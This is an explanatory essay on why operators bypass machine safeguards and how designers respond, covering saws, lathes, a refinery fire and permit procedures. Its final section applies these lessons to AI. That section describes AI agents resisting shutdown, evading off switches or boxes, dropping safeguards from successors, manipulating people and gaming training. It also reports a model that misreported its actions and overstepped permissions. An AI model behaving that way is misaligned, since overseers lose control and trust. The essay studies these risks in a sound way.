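Some safeguards stay out of the way until somebody is about to be hurt. The table saw is a good example of where these help, because its usual guard obstructs the work so much. The blade sticks up through a slot in the table, and the user pushes the wood into it by hand. The guard is a hood over the blade, attached to a plate behind it. The user has to take the hood off to cut a groove partway through a board, because the wood must pass over the blade. The hood also gets in the way when cutting narrow strips.

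The US Consumer Product Safety Commission estimated that emergency departments treated about 30,800 blade-contact injuries from table saws in 2015, including about 4,700 amputations. Its earlier study of injuries from 2007 and 2008 found that the guard was not in use in roughly two-thirds of the accidents, and that someone had removed it in about three-quarters of those. Because these figures cover only injured people, calculating how much the missing guard increased the danger would also require knowing how often people used a saw without a guard and were not hurt.

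Saw makers first tried a better guard. From about 2007, the industry's voluntary standard called for a modular guard that was easier to remove and refit. It came with a riving knife, a plate behind the blade that keeps the cut open and can stay on for most cuts. The Commission found no clear fall in blade-contact injuries between 2004 and 2015. This may be partly because people keep table saws for decades, so many of the 2015 injuries would have happened on older saws. But the modular guard still had to come off for cutting grooves, so it made bypassing easier without removing the main reason for it.

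Stephen Gass, an American physicist and patent lawyer, took another approach with a saw called SawStop. The saw puts a weak electrical signal on the blade. Skin conducts electricity much better than dry wood, so a touch changes the signal, which triggers a spring that drives an aluminium block into the teeth. The blade stops within a few thousandths of a second and drops below the table, and the user usually gets a small cut. The user does nothing differently, and the protection still works with the hood off. Disabling it would gain the user nothing on an ordinary cut in dry wood.

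Wet wood and metal also conduct electricity and can trigger the brake when no finger is near. The user then has to buy a new brake cartridge and often a new blade. The saw therefore has a key-operated override for such materials, but anyone who often cuts wet timber still has a reason to leave the detection off. The brake also does not protect against kickback, in which the blade catches the wood and throws it at the user, so the hood and riving knife are still useful.

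Gass and his colleagues petitioned the Commission in 2003 to require this kind of protection. In 2017 it proposed that when a probe representing a finger moves into the blade at 1 metre per second, the saw must not cut deeper than 3.5 millimetres, which gives it roughly 3.5 thousandths of a second to act. The Commission issued a revised proposal in 2023, but neither proposal has become a final rule, so the technology remains optional in the United States. Opponents objected to SawStop's patents and to the price, since the Commission expected the cheapest saws to more than double in cost.

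### Whether redesign reduces bypassing

The case for redesign is strong, but hardly anyone has measured its effect. Haghighi collected 82 proposals for preventing bypassing and concluded that most were only recommendations. The three practical tools among them were the IFA table, a checklist for buying machines, and a checklist for finding and stopping bypassing in a plant. The most common proposals were to improve the design of machines and safeguards, consult employees before buying machines, supervise adequately, train people, and inspect interlocks periodically.

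This ranking is by popularity, and many of its entries come from the same few studies. Respondents to the later German survey favoured management commitment, perhaps because most were safety professionals, who can influence managers more easily than they can redesign machines.

The reasons for bypassing are indirect evidence that better design could reduce it. Suva, a Swiss accident insurer, surveyed 300 companies and found defeated protective devices in half of them. The reasons Haghighi quotes include saving time (22.8%), poor ergonomics (15.4%), an unsuitable machine (15.4%), convenience (13.4%), habit (8.7%), and orders or tolerance from managers (6%). A better machine could address the first four, which add up to 67%, or about 52% if the two identical figures are one answer that Haghighi listed twice. Either way, design could not address a substantial minority of the reasons.

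Suva also ran a campaign aimed at employers, and Haghighi reports that it significantly reduced bypassing. This is the closest thing to a before-and-after result from factories, but she cites a 2007 publication and gives no figures. The campaign combined information with stricter checks, so any improvement may have had little to do with machine design.

*Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* cites the 2006 German study's finding that half of the bypassed machines carried the CE mark. The mark is normally the manufacturer's own declaration that a machine meets European requirements, so it doesn't show that anyone independent has checked whether operators can do their work with the door shut. Some people told the HSE researchers that guards were there less to protect operators than to protect designers who wanted to claim compliance.

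The figure cannot show whether the mark helps, however, without the share of all machines that had one. If that share is *c*, and half of the bypassed machines have the mark, then the bypass rate among marked machines divided by the rate among unmarked ones is

$\frac{0.5/c}{0.5/(1-c)} = \frac{1-c}{c}$

People bypassed marked machines 2.3 times as often as unmarked ones if 30% of machines in use had the mark, but less than half as often if 70% had it. Either share is conceivable, because the directive had applied since 1993 and the researchers collected their data in 2004.

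Half is still too many when the rules require makers to consider misuse. KANBrief gave one likely reason in 2012: few standards for particular kinds of machine said how to prevent bypassing, and some lacked operating modes that people needed. If a machine has its own standard, ISO says that standard takes precedence over ISO 14119. A designer can therefore comply fully with a lathe standard that sets too low a speed limit for set-up, and still produce a lathe whose interlocks operators will bypass.

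This literature contains no controlled study of a redesigned industrial guard. The Quebec researchers measured whether safety specialists liked their tool, and HSE's researchers suggested improvements without testing them. The American figures on modular saw guards cover the years before and after a redesign and show no benefit, but the redesign left the main obstruction in place. The comparison of 1975 cars is more encouraging because drivers disabled a continuous buzzer less often than a starter interlock, but it relied on memory.

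A proper trial could be fairly small. Suppose that operators bypass the interlocks on 40% of lathes of one model, close to the German estimate for wood and metal processing, and that a new door and software would reduce this to 20%. Researchers would need about 80 lathes with the changes and 80 without to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. They could check the door switches on unannounced visits or use the lathes' own records, since a lathe that has made 50 hand-loaded parts without registering an open door must have a bypassed switch.

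### Cost, unforeseen tasks and extra risk

Whether a redesign pays for itself depends partly on whether operators were already bypassing the interlock. In the earlier example, working with the door closed added 30 minutes a shift, or 120 hours over 240 shifts a year. At €40 an hour, a company whose operators respect the interlock would gain €4,800 a year from a lathe without that delay. A company whose operators block the switch already has those 120 hours, so the new lathe would only improve safety. The companies that most need the better lathe therefore have the least financial reason to buy it, unless they count the cost of accidents or an inspector orders them to change.

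A guard that prevents necessary work also counts as waste in lean manufacturing, the practice of removing every step that adds no value. A 2008 article in Professional Safety, an American trade journal, describes such a guard as high in waste and low in risk until somebody removes it, which lowers the waste and raises the risk. The article presents B11 TR7, an American guidance document that has companies look for a design low in both. This is easiest before the machine is built. The owner of an old lathe with a slow chuck and a scratched window may be able to afford a new window but not a new brake.

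Designers cannot list every task in advance. The HSE researchers found operators defeating interlocks to machine the insides of pipes, replace a collet (a sleeve that grips the part) and polish, as well as for more predictable jobs. Operators also defeated them when a workpiece was too large for the guard to close around. A general-purpose lathe in a repair shop may be needed next year for a job that nobody has thought of today. Procter advises discussing all of the work with operators, from setting to cleaning, but they can only describe the jobs they already do.

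The list of tasks therefore has to be updated after delivery. IFA says people can use its method at any time, even on a machine already in service, so a company could repeat it whenever it takes on a new kind of part. The company could pass its findings to the manufacturer, who otherwise has little way of learning that customers polish parts on the lathe. Until the manufacturer provides a proper solution, the company has to refuse the job, do it another way, or permit a bypass under controlled conditions.

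Better protection might also make people less careful. In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had responded to mandatory safety equipment by driving more dangerously, cancelling out the lives it saved. Later research on seat-belt laws found little or no such effect, but it is plausible in a workshop. A saw that turns an amputation into a scratch reduces *H*, the harm the user expects in the formula for bypassing, so he may take off the hood more often or push the wood with his fingers.

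Saw users would have to become much more careless to cancel the benefit of the blade brake. If the brake cuts the average harm from touching the blade to a twentieth of what it was, users would have to touch it 20 times as often to be as badly off as before. If they touched it twice as often, the total harm would still be only a tenth of the original. Carelessness is a stronger objection for hazards the brake does not cover, because a user who trusts it and leaves off the riving knife faces the full danger of kickback.

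Operators may similarly use special operating modes for jobs they could do with the door shut. An operator who likes to stand close to the work might run short cutting jobs in set-up mode all day. A low speed limit discourages this, since production at 50 revolutions a minute would take far too long. Raising the limit makes the mode useful for more of the jobs that now lead to bypassing, but it also makes it more tempting to work with the door open unnecessarily.

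## Making bypassing harder, and permitting it under control

Redesign rarely removes every reason to bypass an interlock, so in the last step of ISO's procedure, designers make the interlock harder to defeat. People also have legitimate reasons to switch off a safeguard temporarily, such as testing a sensor, and process plants and research laboratories permit this under written rules.

### Coded switches, fixed parts and door signals

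A coded switch prevents bypassing with spare actuators from other machines, but people can still unscrew the machine's own actuator from the door and leave it in the switch. Designers can prevent this by fixing the actuator permanently, for example with screws that turn only one way. Engineering Update's *How to prevent operator bypass*, a trade article, also suggests hiding the parts inside the door or frame, but warns that this may not stop maintenance staff.

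A chart by Pilz matches these measures to the level of coding. Permanent fixing is enough for a highly coded switch. For a switch with low or medium coding, the designer must also put it out of reach or out of sight, or have the control system check the actuator's identity. Fortress Safety reported that a draft of the current ISO standard ruled out security screws, probably because anyone can buy a screwdriver that fits them.

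The control system can also look for signs of a bypass. If an operator loads every part by hand, the door has to open between parts, so a signal that stays at "door shut" for ten parts means something is wrong. ISO's *Design to minimize defeat possibilities* (2007), an amendment to an earlier edition of the standard, lists cyclical testing among the measures against defeat. For example, a lathe might not run at the start of a shift until its control system has registered the door opening and closing.

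The formula for the operator's decision gives an idea of how much this would help. The operator who saved 30 minutes a shift spent 12 minutes blocking the switch once a year. If the test made him do it every shift, his net gain would fall from 27.45 minutes to

$G = 30 - 2 - 0.5 - 12 = 15.5$

so he would still be better off with the switch blocked, and with practice he would need less than 12 minutes. At four openings a shift he would save only three minutes, and the test would make bypassing pointless. Detection is therefore most useful once a redesign has made the motive small.

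Locking the bypass switch and giving a supervisor the key brings a second person into the decision. This works only if no other key fits the lock. Britain's Science and Technology Facilities Council (STFC, 2023), which runs research laboratories, keeps a register of key numbers because a duplicate key could compromise a safety system.

People can also make their own keys. SafeWork SA (2023), South Australia's workplace regulator, described a computer-controlled machine that trapped a worker and broke their ribs after somebody had overridden its door interlock with a home-made metal key. The regulator told employers to inspect and test safety devices, make sure nobody overrides them, and train workers. It did not suggest finding out why somebody had wanted the door open.

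### The timer at the Rotterdam refinery

In August 2017 a furnace caught fire at Esso's Rotterdam refinery, where the company had made one kind of bypass harder but left another available. Gas burners heated a liquid, mostly toluene and xylenes, as it flowed through tubes. The flow carried heat away from the tubes, which would overheat if it stopped, so a low-flow interlock was meant to shut off the burners.

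*An Interlock Bypass Bites Again* (2025), a bulletin from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, says that the company had recognised the danger of bypassing this interlock several years earlier and had programmed a timer to end the bypass after five minutes of low flow. But it had left the older bypass switches, which had no timer, out in the plant. Operators thought five minutes was too short, so they routinely used the old switches without following the company's procedure for managing bypasses.

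*Xylene Column Reboiler Tube Rupture and Major Fire* (Marsh, 2022) describes a fire that followed the bypassing of an interlock. An electrical fault had shut down all six furnaces in the unit, and the crew decided to restart them while they were still hot. Then the pump feeding one furnace failed. The standby pump was out for maintenance, which the control-room operator did not know, and about 250 alarms were going off every ten minutes. At 20:29 the crew bypassed the low-flow interlock at the local panel and restarted the burners with nothing flowing through the tubes. One tube burst, and the crew discovered the fire at 21:22. Almost 110 tonnes of liquid escaped. Nobody was hurt, but the unit was out of service for about a year.

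Openbaar Ministerie's *Feitenrelaas bij persbericht* (2023), the Dutch prosecutors' statement of facts, faults Esso for restarting the furnace before checking and starting the pump, and for using overrides that the procedure did not permit. The crew may have thought the risk was small. Human Factors Engineering's *Why is the recent ESSO fire investigation important for ergonomics* (2019), an article by two ergonomists, says that operators assumed the flow meters were faulty. The shutdown would then have looked like a nuisance trip.

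A five-minute bypass begun at 20:29 would have ended at 20:34, shutting off the burners 48 minutes before the crew discovered the fire. The timer would probably have prevented the accident if the crew had used the bypass it controlled. But it did not change their wish to restart the furnace, and it gave operators a reason to prefer the older switches, which nobody was managing. It is hard to say that the timer made things worse, because the crew might have used those switches anyway, but leaving them in place was more clearly a mistake.

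After the fire, refinery staff studied the timers and concluded that five minutes was enough. If they were right, the company could have shown this to the operators years earlier, and perhaps removed their reason for avoiding the timer. The company also changed all the untimed switches to require a supervisor's key. But the shift team leader had taken part in the decision to restart the furnaces on the night of the fire, and might well have handed over the key.

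### Authorised bypass, step by step

Procedures at plants and laboratories differ in detail, but most have the same parts. Suppose the technician from the first section has to test a pressure sensor on a boiler, which means blocking its trip for an hour.

1. **Request.** The technician asks in writing to bypass one named device. AIChE's *Temporary Instrumentation and Controls Bypass* (2018) recommends clear labels on the equipment, so that nobody bypasses the wrong one. For particle accelerators, Washington State Legislature (2002) requires approval from a radiation safety officer or committee.
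2. **Reason.** The approver asks whether the bypass is necessary and whether this is a good time. If the boiler has a second sensor, the technician can test the first without losing the trip. *Temporary Interlock Bypass* (2018), a guide to industry practice, suggests choosing a day shift and a period of stable operation. It also says to review the bypass as a change to the plant, like any other process change.
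3. **Substitute protection.** A colleague watches a separate gauge, with clear instructions on what to do if the pressure rises. Somebody checks beforehand that the gauge works. At the Spallation Neutron Source, an American research accelerator, SNS procedures include such measures in the definition of a temporary change.
4. **Time limit.** The permit ends after an hour. Where possible, the control system restores the trip by itself. If a permit runs for many hours, CCPS, AIChE's process-safety centre, wants staff to check again that conditions haven't changed and the substitute protection still works.
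5. **Display.** A tag on the device and a notice in the control room tell everyone that the trip is off. The bypass also goes into the logbook, and operators discuss it when the shift changes.
6. **Restoration.** The technician removes the bypass and then the tag. Jefferson Lab's *Interlock Bypass Procedure*, from an American physics laboratory, requires this order, and requires staff to identify a bypass before they install it. If somebody stops halfway through either job, the worst result is a tag on a working interlock.
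7. **Record.** The log keeps the device, the reason, the approver and the times. If it shows the same trip bypassed at every start-up, the plant probably needs a different trip or start-up procedure.

The time limit can greatly reduce the risk. If the boiler needs its trip once in ten years (87,600 hours), the chance that this happens during a one-hour bypass is about 1 in 88,000. If the technician forgets to restore the trip and nobody notices for a year, the chance is about 1 in 10. These odds assume that the danger is equally likely at any hour, so they would greatly understate the risk during a furnace start-up, when a loss of flow is more likely than usual.

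Bypass permits can also fail. AIChE attributes an accident at the sterilisation company Sterigenics to poor training of the person who approved the bypass and a lack of substitute protection, and one at Bayer CropScience to a systematic failure of the bypass programme. It also warns that approvers who are short of time can slip into a "seems OK to proceed" attitude.

A permit also takes time to get. If the form takes an hour and the job takes five minutes, people have a strong incentive to skip the form. A plant that wants operators to use its procedure has to make it quick enough for routine work, or remove the need for the bypass, as AIChE suggests doing for start-ups by automating it.

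### What IEC 61511 requires

IEC 61511 is the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for automatic safety systems in process plants. Elliott, in *A bypass by any name is risky*, quotes its clauses on bypassing. His employer, Schneider Electric, sells software for managing bypasses, which may explain his low opinion of key switches, but the clauses are the same whichever method a plant uses. The standard requires the following:

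- Designers must minimise the need to bypass the system while hazards are present.
- Key locks, passwords or similar means, backed by effective management controls, must prevent unauthorised use of bypass switches. At Chernobyl, a jumper wire was enough.
- A plant may keep running with a device bypassed only if a hazard analysis has found that substitute measures are in place and reduce the risk adequately.
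- Operators must know the procedures for the bypass, the longest time it may last, and what to do before ending it.
- Operators must have training in when to use each bypass switch.

The operators' display also has to show the status information critical to keeping the protection working, which may include whether a function is bypassed. According to a note in the standard, designers can also consider automatic time limits and a cap on the number of bypasses active at once. The standard therefore requires a maximum bypass time but doesn't require a timer, like the one at Rotterdam, to enforce it.

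### Brazier's case against adding interlocks

Designers can also create new problems by adding too many interlocks. In *Interlocking isolation valves*, the safety consultant Brazier (2017) argues that "less is more", using the example of trapped-key systems, which make people operate valves in a fixed order. Operating the first valve releases a key that fits the next one, and the last key opens the door of the vessel.

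Pipeline companies use such systems on the chamber where workers load a pig, a device that travels through the pipe to clean or inspect it. An interlock makes sense there because opening the chamber under pressure would be very dangerous. But some systems have more than 20 keys and over 50 interlocked steps. An operator told Brazier that interlocks were "a complete nightmare" most of the time, because they worked only if everything was in exactly the expected state. Brazier asked further questions and learned of workarounds and the use of master keys.

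An interlock designed around one task can block others. Suppose a vessel has two relief valves, which let out excess pressure, and an interlock prevents anyone from shutting off both. This is a good safeguard, but isolating the whole vessel for maintenance then requires a master key, and whoever has the key can defeat the interlock at other times. Brazier would still interlock the relief valves' inlets but sees no clear benefit in interlocking the outlets too.

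Workers can also trust interlocks too much. A design or maintenance error may let a key fit the wrong valve, and the person holding it may take the fit as proof that the valve is safe to open. In 2004, an explosion at a Formosa Plastics plant killed five workers after an operator went to the wrong reactor. The interlock correctly kept the drain valve shut, but he thought the control sequence was faulty and opened the valve with an air hose meant for emergencies. During the release, staff believed the drain could not be the source because it was interlocked.

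Brazier illustrates the loss of attention with a simple vessel. A technician closes an inlet valve and an outlet valve, opens a vent to release the pressure, watches the vent to check that neither valve leaks, and opens the door. Brazier assumes that technicians forget a step once in 1,000 times if they understand it fully, once in 100 if they don't see why it matters, and once in 10 if they are merely following the keys. He says these rates have no scientific basis.

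The table applies them to 10,000 door openings. Failing to watch the vent does harm only if a valve leaks, so the last column includes an invented leak rate of one opening in 100.

| Interlocked valves | Vent left shut | Vent not watched | Total errors | Dangerous openings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 100 | 110 | 11 |
| Inlet and outlet | 100 | 100 | 200 | 101 |
| Inlet, outlet and vent | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
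| Vent only | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1 |

Brazier counts about nine times as many errors with all three valves interlocked as with no interlocks, but about the same number of dangerous openings. Interlocking only the vent is best on both measures. The case against interlocking all three depends on the assumption that technicians who follow keys are ten times more likely to forget to watch the vent. If their attention did not drop, three interlocks would do as well as one, but Brazier has no measurements of whether it drops.

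Interlocks can also fail. Brazier assumes that a technician who has the key because of a fault will miss a closed vent one time in ten. On that assumption, the vent interlock is still better than none if it fails in fewer than one in 100 openings.

For the pig chamber, Brazier suggests an interlock that releases the door key when several pressure gauges read atmospheric. This checks directly for the main danger and gives the technician fewer keys to keep track of. He relies on permits and written procedures for the rest, and these work only as well as people follow them. His argument also applies less to a lathe, where one switch on one door adds very little complexity.

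### When obstacles are the right tool

Obstacles to bypassing work best for rare tasks. Few companies would redesign a machine for a job that comes up once a year, and spending an hour on a permit for it is reasonable. The same permit would be unworkable for a door that operators open 40 times a shift.

They are also justified where a single bypass could kill someone, because even a few people who still have a reason to bypass may be too many. Jefferson Lab uses tags and logs for bypasses on equipment, but it has separate rules for the system that protects people from the accelerator.

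The strongest reason to make bypassing harder is that it can endanger people who did not choose it, and an operator weighing his own gains and risks may not consider them. Colleagues may use a machine without knowing that somebody has bypassed its interlock, and a refinery crew that blocks an automatic shutdown may put neighbours at risk.

Making the permitted method faster reduces the benefit of bypassing, but it does not make the operator consider these people. Somebody else has to consider them before the bypass begins. A supervisor with the same production target may do this badly, so it makes sense that Washington's rule for accelerators gives the decision to a radiation safety officer or committee.

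## What the operator findings imply for AI design, and where the comparison fails

Safety engineers studied what operators did to their machines and learned to remove the motive for bypassing an interlock before adding obstacles. Some AI safety researchers reached nearly the same rule by asking what a very capable AI would do about an off switch that got in its way. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls his version the non-adversarial principle.

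### The non-adversarial principle

Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle*, an entry in an online reference work that Yudkowsky used for his ideas on AI, gives the design rule that an advanced AI and the people running it should never come into conflict. Designers should not build a program that looks for ways to harm people and then try to stop it from succeeding. It follows, Yudkowsky writes in *The AI must tolerate your safety measures*, that whenever somebody proposes a safeguard, the designers should immediately ask how to keep it from setting the AI against them.

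In this literature, an AI "wants" something if it picks actions that make that thing more likely. The word implies nothing about feelings.

Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that might destroy its off switch. Before designers post armed guards around the switch, he would have them ask how to build an AI that doesn't mind when somebody presses it. Another of his examples is a box, meaning any arrangement that cuts an AI off from the outside world. Before designers surround the computer with metal cages and 15 metres of concrete, he would have them ask how to build an AI that cares only about things inside the box.

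His reason is that everything a program does follows from what its designers built. If the program is searching for a way out of the box, they have chosen to run that search and are hoping it finds nothing. That hope is justified only if they have thought of every way out, including strange ones such as sending a phone signal by varying how the computer uses its memory.

Yudkowsky would still use barriers, such as keeping an unfinished AI off the internet, for the same reason that nuclear power stations have a concrete shell around the reactor. The shell is there in case the core melts, though no operator intends it to. Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* distinguishes three approaches. Directing an AI means making it want the right thing. Limiting it means keeping it from thinking or acting in areas where its goals might be wrong. Opposing it, the last choice, means stopping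 it from doing something it is trying to do.

Yudkowsky's approach to AI and the ISO 14119 procedure for machine guards both put removing the motive for a bypass ahead of adding a barrier against it. But the ISO procedure ends once the designer has removed the motive, while Yudkowsky would add the barrier anyway. That extra caution makes sense if designers can be less sure about an AI's motives than about an operator's.

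### The same order in numbers

Suppose an AI agent is working on a task that is worth 10 to it if finished and nothing if stopped. A safeguard will stop the task with probability 0.3. Bypassing the safeguard takes time and effort that the agent values at 1. Leaving the safeguard alone has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = 7, while bypassing it has a value of 10 − 1 = 9, so the agent gains 2 by bypassing it.

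In general, the gain from bypassing is

$G = b(F - V) - c$

where *b* is the chance that the safeguard blocks the task, *F* is the value of finishing, *V* is the value the agent places on being stopped, and *c* is the cost of the bypass.

| Case | Leaves the safeguard alone | Bypasses it | Gain from bypassing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being stopped is worth 0, bypass costs 1 | 7 | 9 | 2 |
| Designers raise the cost to 5 | 7 | 5 | −2 |
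| The agent finds another route that costs 1 | 7 | 9 | 2 |
| Being stopped is worth 10, bypass costs 1 | 10 | 9 | −1 |
| Being stopped is worth 10, bypass costs 0.1 | 10 | 9.9 | −0.1 |
| Being stopped is worth 8, bypass costs 1 | 9.4 | 9 | −0.4 |
| Being stopped is worth 8, bypass costs 0.1 | 9.4 | 9.9 | 0.5 |

Raising the bypass cost to 5 is like fitting a coded switch. It works until the agent finds a route the designers missed, as the Rotterdam crew did when they used the old switches that had no timer. If the agent values being stopped as much as finishing, any bypass leaves it worse off by the cost of that bypass, even one nobody has thought of. The agent would be indifferent only to a bypass with no cost.

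The last two rows show the risk of only partly removing the reason to bypass a safeguard. When being stopped is worth 8, the agent leaves the safeguard alone if bypassing it carries a penalty of 1, but not if it finds a way that carries a penalty of 0.1. Similarly, if a lathe door is only somewhat faster, operators may still bypass its interlock once they find an easy enough way.

Machine designers cannot change how much an operator cares about finishing, so they change *b* and *V* instead. A detector with fewer false trips lowers *b*. A special operating mode raises *V*, because an operator who meets the interlock can still get the job done. Designers could do something similar for an AI agent without changing its goals. If a blocked agent could hand the task to a person who finishes it, and this was worth 9 to the agent, a bypass with a drawback of 1 would leave the agent 0.7 worse off.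 The next section covers experiments that offer AI agents a permitted alternative like this.

Penalties are part of *c* and have the same weakness as the rest of it. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong, 2015), a MIRI paper, discusses an AI whose goals include a penalty for deceiving its programmers. If the AI still benefits when they believe something false, the penalty only gives it a reason to look for ways of misleading them that don't meet the definition of deception. Soares and colleagues think it unwise to build a system "that wants to resist its creators but cannot".

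### Indifference, and why an exact balance is hard

In the fourth and fifth rows of the table, the agent is indifferent to the safeguard because being stopped is as good as finishing, so it gains nothing by triggering the safeguard or preventing its use. Armstrong (2010) introduced the idea in *Utility indifference* with the example of a person who sits with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of betrayal. A capable AI could get round this by taking control of the explosives, the detonator or the person, but an indifferent AI would have no reason to.

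The balance has to be exact, or close to it. If being stopped were worth 15, the agent would expect 11.5 from carrying on normally but 14 from spending 1 to make sure somebody stopped it. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent that cannot press its own off switch might deliberately do harm so that people press it.

Goldstein (2024) thinks this problem is less serious, and argues in *Shutdown seeking AI* for building AI whose goal is to be shut down. If such an AI can reach its own off switch, it will press it. If it learns how to escape human control, it will use that ability to shut itself down, which would also warn people that it had become dangerous. But it does useful work only while the switch is out of reach, which is also when it might have reason to manipulate people.

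A fixed value of 10 would soon be wrong too. If the task turned out to be worth 20, bypassing at a cost of 1 would again gain 2. The version that Soares and colleagues analyse therefore recalculates the balance for each action *a* that the agent considers. The agent has a normal goal, $U_N$, and a shutdown goal, $U_S$, which applies once somebody presses the switch. To the shutdown goal the designers add a correction:

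$f(a) = E[U_N \mid \text{not pressed}; a] - E[U_S \mid \text{pressed}; a]$

Here *E* means the expected value. The first part gives the agent the value it would have expected if nobody had pressed the switch, and the second subtracts the value it expects from shutting down. If finishing is worth 10 and an orderly shutdown is worth 4, the correction is 6, and the agent expects 10 either way. If finishing becomes worth 20, the correction rises to 16.

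### Why an indifferent agent lets its safeguards lapse

The correction also makes up for what the agent would lose if the safeguard were damaged. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that runs a construction project and writes the software for its heavy machinery. It could write the software so that the machines halt safely when somebody presses the switch. Suppose the extra work lowers the project's value from 10 to 9.9, and that machinery still running after the switch is pressed scores −100 under the shutdown goal.

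| | Machinery obeys the switch | Machinery ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Value if nobody presses the switch | 9.9 | 10 |
| Shutdown goal's rating if somebody does | 4 | −100 |
| Correction | 5.9 | 110 |
| Total if somebody does | 9.9 | 10 |

The worse the disaster, the larger the correction, so the total stays equal to the value of the uninterrupted project. The agent therefore leaves out the stop function to save 0.1. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however small the saving and however bad the result. Yudkowsky makes the same point about an AI that rewrites its own code. If it is indifferent to a safeguard, it will tend to leave it out of the next version because it gains nothing by keeping it.

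Factories have a milder form of this problem. An operator who is never delayed by a light curtain has no reason to tape over it, but he also has no reason to clean its lens or report a fault. The maintenance department does that work. If an AI agent writes its own successors, either someone else needs to maintain the safeguard in them, or the agent needs its own reason to keep it.

Giving an AI that reason is difficult. An AI motivated to keep its off switch working might report a fault or repair it, but Yudkowsky warns that it might also substitute its own idea of what an off switch should do. Soares and colleagues add that an AI told to preserve its shutdown function above all else could use large amounts of resources checking it repeatedly. Yudkowsky therefore prefers an AI that leaves most safeguards alone. He makes an exception for safeguards in code that the AI may rewrite or pass on,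 which it needs at least some positive motivation to preserve.

Indifference in this form has another flaw. Because the agent's total always equals what it expects when nobody presses the switch, it plans as if nobody ever will. Suppose a fair coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so the toss is worth 5 on average. If the agent builds an arm that presses the switch whenever the coin lands tails, the switch stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. The agent would then value its position at 10 instead of 5, so it builds the arm.

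An operator would face the same temptation if, whenever a trip cut his shift short, his company paid him his average pay for uninterrupted shifts. If he tripped the machine on every bad day, those days would not count toward the average.

Soares and colleagues set five requirements for an AI with an off switch:

1. It shuts down when somebody presses the switch.
2. It has no incentive to prevent this.
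3. It has no incentive to cause it.
4. Any successors or helper programs it creates also obey the switch.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

The indifferent agent meets the first requirement but fails the fourth completely. The coin example shows how it can fail the third, and it can fail the second in the same way, by removing a device that would press the switch after good news. It meets the fifth only in an awkward sense, since it pursues the normal goal as though no one could interrupt it. In 2015 the researchers knew of no design that met all five requirements.

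Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes several other attempts and their flaws. In one, the agent treats the chance that the switch is pressed as fixed, say at 25%, whatever it does. If an asteroid were almost certain to hit the Earth, this agent could commit itself to pressing the switch only if the asteroid hit, and would then act as if the chance of a hit had dropped to 25%.

According to the same Arbital entry, Armstrong and Laurent Orseau found a more encouraging result when they studied how interruptions affect simpler systems that learn by trial and error. Q-learning, a common method, values a situation by the best action available from it. An interruption doesn't lower that value, so the system doesn't learn to avoid being interrupted. Another method, SARSA, uses what actually happened next, so it may learn to avoid situations in which people interrupt it, though a small change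 to the method fixes this. A company does something similar when it excludes time lost to trips from an operator's target.

These systems could not rewrite themselves, so the result says nothing about the fourth requirement. Current AI agents also generally learn by other methods.

### Likenesses and differences

Arbital's explanation of why an AI with a harmless goal would resist being switched off closely matches HSE's account of operators, who mostly commit violations because they want to do the job. An AI that is fetching coffee would have a reason to prevent its shutdown even if it did not fear death, because it cannot fetch the coffee once it is off.

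Blocking one way around a safeguard also seems to lead to another, for AI as for operators. In Arbital's account, an AI that wants its off switch to exist still wants nobody to press it. If designers make it want the switch pressed whenever people choose to press it, it has a reason to influence their choice. If they make it want to shut down after a press, it has a reason to build a second program to fetch the coffee. This is a theoretical argument about how a capable AI would behave, whereas the findings about operators come from real factories.

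The comparison is weaker in other respects:

| | Machine operator | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Usual reason to bypass | To get the job done | To complete the task |
| When designers block one route | Often finds another | May find another |
| Risk to itself | Can lose a hand | None |
| Punishment | Matters somewhat | Matters only as far as training makes it matter |
| Search for a bypass | A few people trying a few methods | Possibly many copies trying many methods quickly |
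| Source of its goals | Ordinary human needs | Training |
| What designers can change | The machine | The safeguard and, imperfectly, the goals |
| Successors | Newcomers learn from colleagues | May write its own |
| How others find out | Inspections and interviews | Records of every action, and tests it may recognise |

An operator's fear matters most where he gains little by bypassing a safeguard. In the lathe example, fear of injury and punishment meant that he would tolerate a delay of just under four seconds per opening. Without those fears, only the effort of blocking the switch would deter him, and that came to 0.05 minutes, or three seconds, a shift. Over 40 openings, he would have reason to block the switch if the door delayed him by more than 0.075 seconds each time. Designers who rely on making a safeguard convenient therefore have much less room for error with an agent that fears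 nothing.

The number of routes tried matters even more. If each way round a safeguard had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of working, a person who tried five would have a 0.5% chance of success, and an AI agent that tried 5,000 would have a 99.3% chance. To reduce the agent's chance to 0.5%, designers would have to make each route a thousand times less likely to work. These numbers are invented, and real routes are not independent, but the example shows how a safeguard that has held against people for years could fail quickly against an AI.

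In *AI safety mindset*, Yudkowsky compares this with the difference between building bridges and making secret codes. An engineer needs one design that stands up, while a code has to survive every attack its opponents can think of. He adds that more complicated codes are often easier to break. The German Enigma machine of the Second World War had an extra wheel that scrambled each letter further, but the wheel also prevented any letter from being encoded as itself, which helped the codebreakers. Brazier's warning about valves with 20 keys is similar, though he was worried about confused technicians rather than determined attackers.

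### Goals that come from training

Operators want to finish the job, see what they are doing and go home on time. Designers can easily understand these wishes because they share most of them and can ask about the rest, so they change the machine instead of trying to change the operator.

Designers of an AI can try to change what it wants. No guard designer can make an operator indifferent to a 45-second wait, but training could in principle produce an agent that doesn't mind being stopped. However, training also shapes goals in ways nobody intended, and designers can't read the resulting goals directly. In reinforcement learning, a system tries many actions and training strengthens those that earn a high score, including cheating if it scores well.

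OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra shows that training can make a model worse in this respect. The AI blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model did worse than its predecessor on tests of alignment, which is how well a model does what people want. It was less honest about what it had done, and it would continue a task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI cancelled the release.

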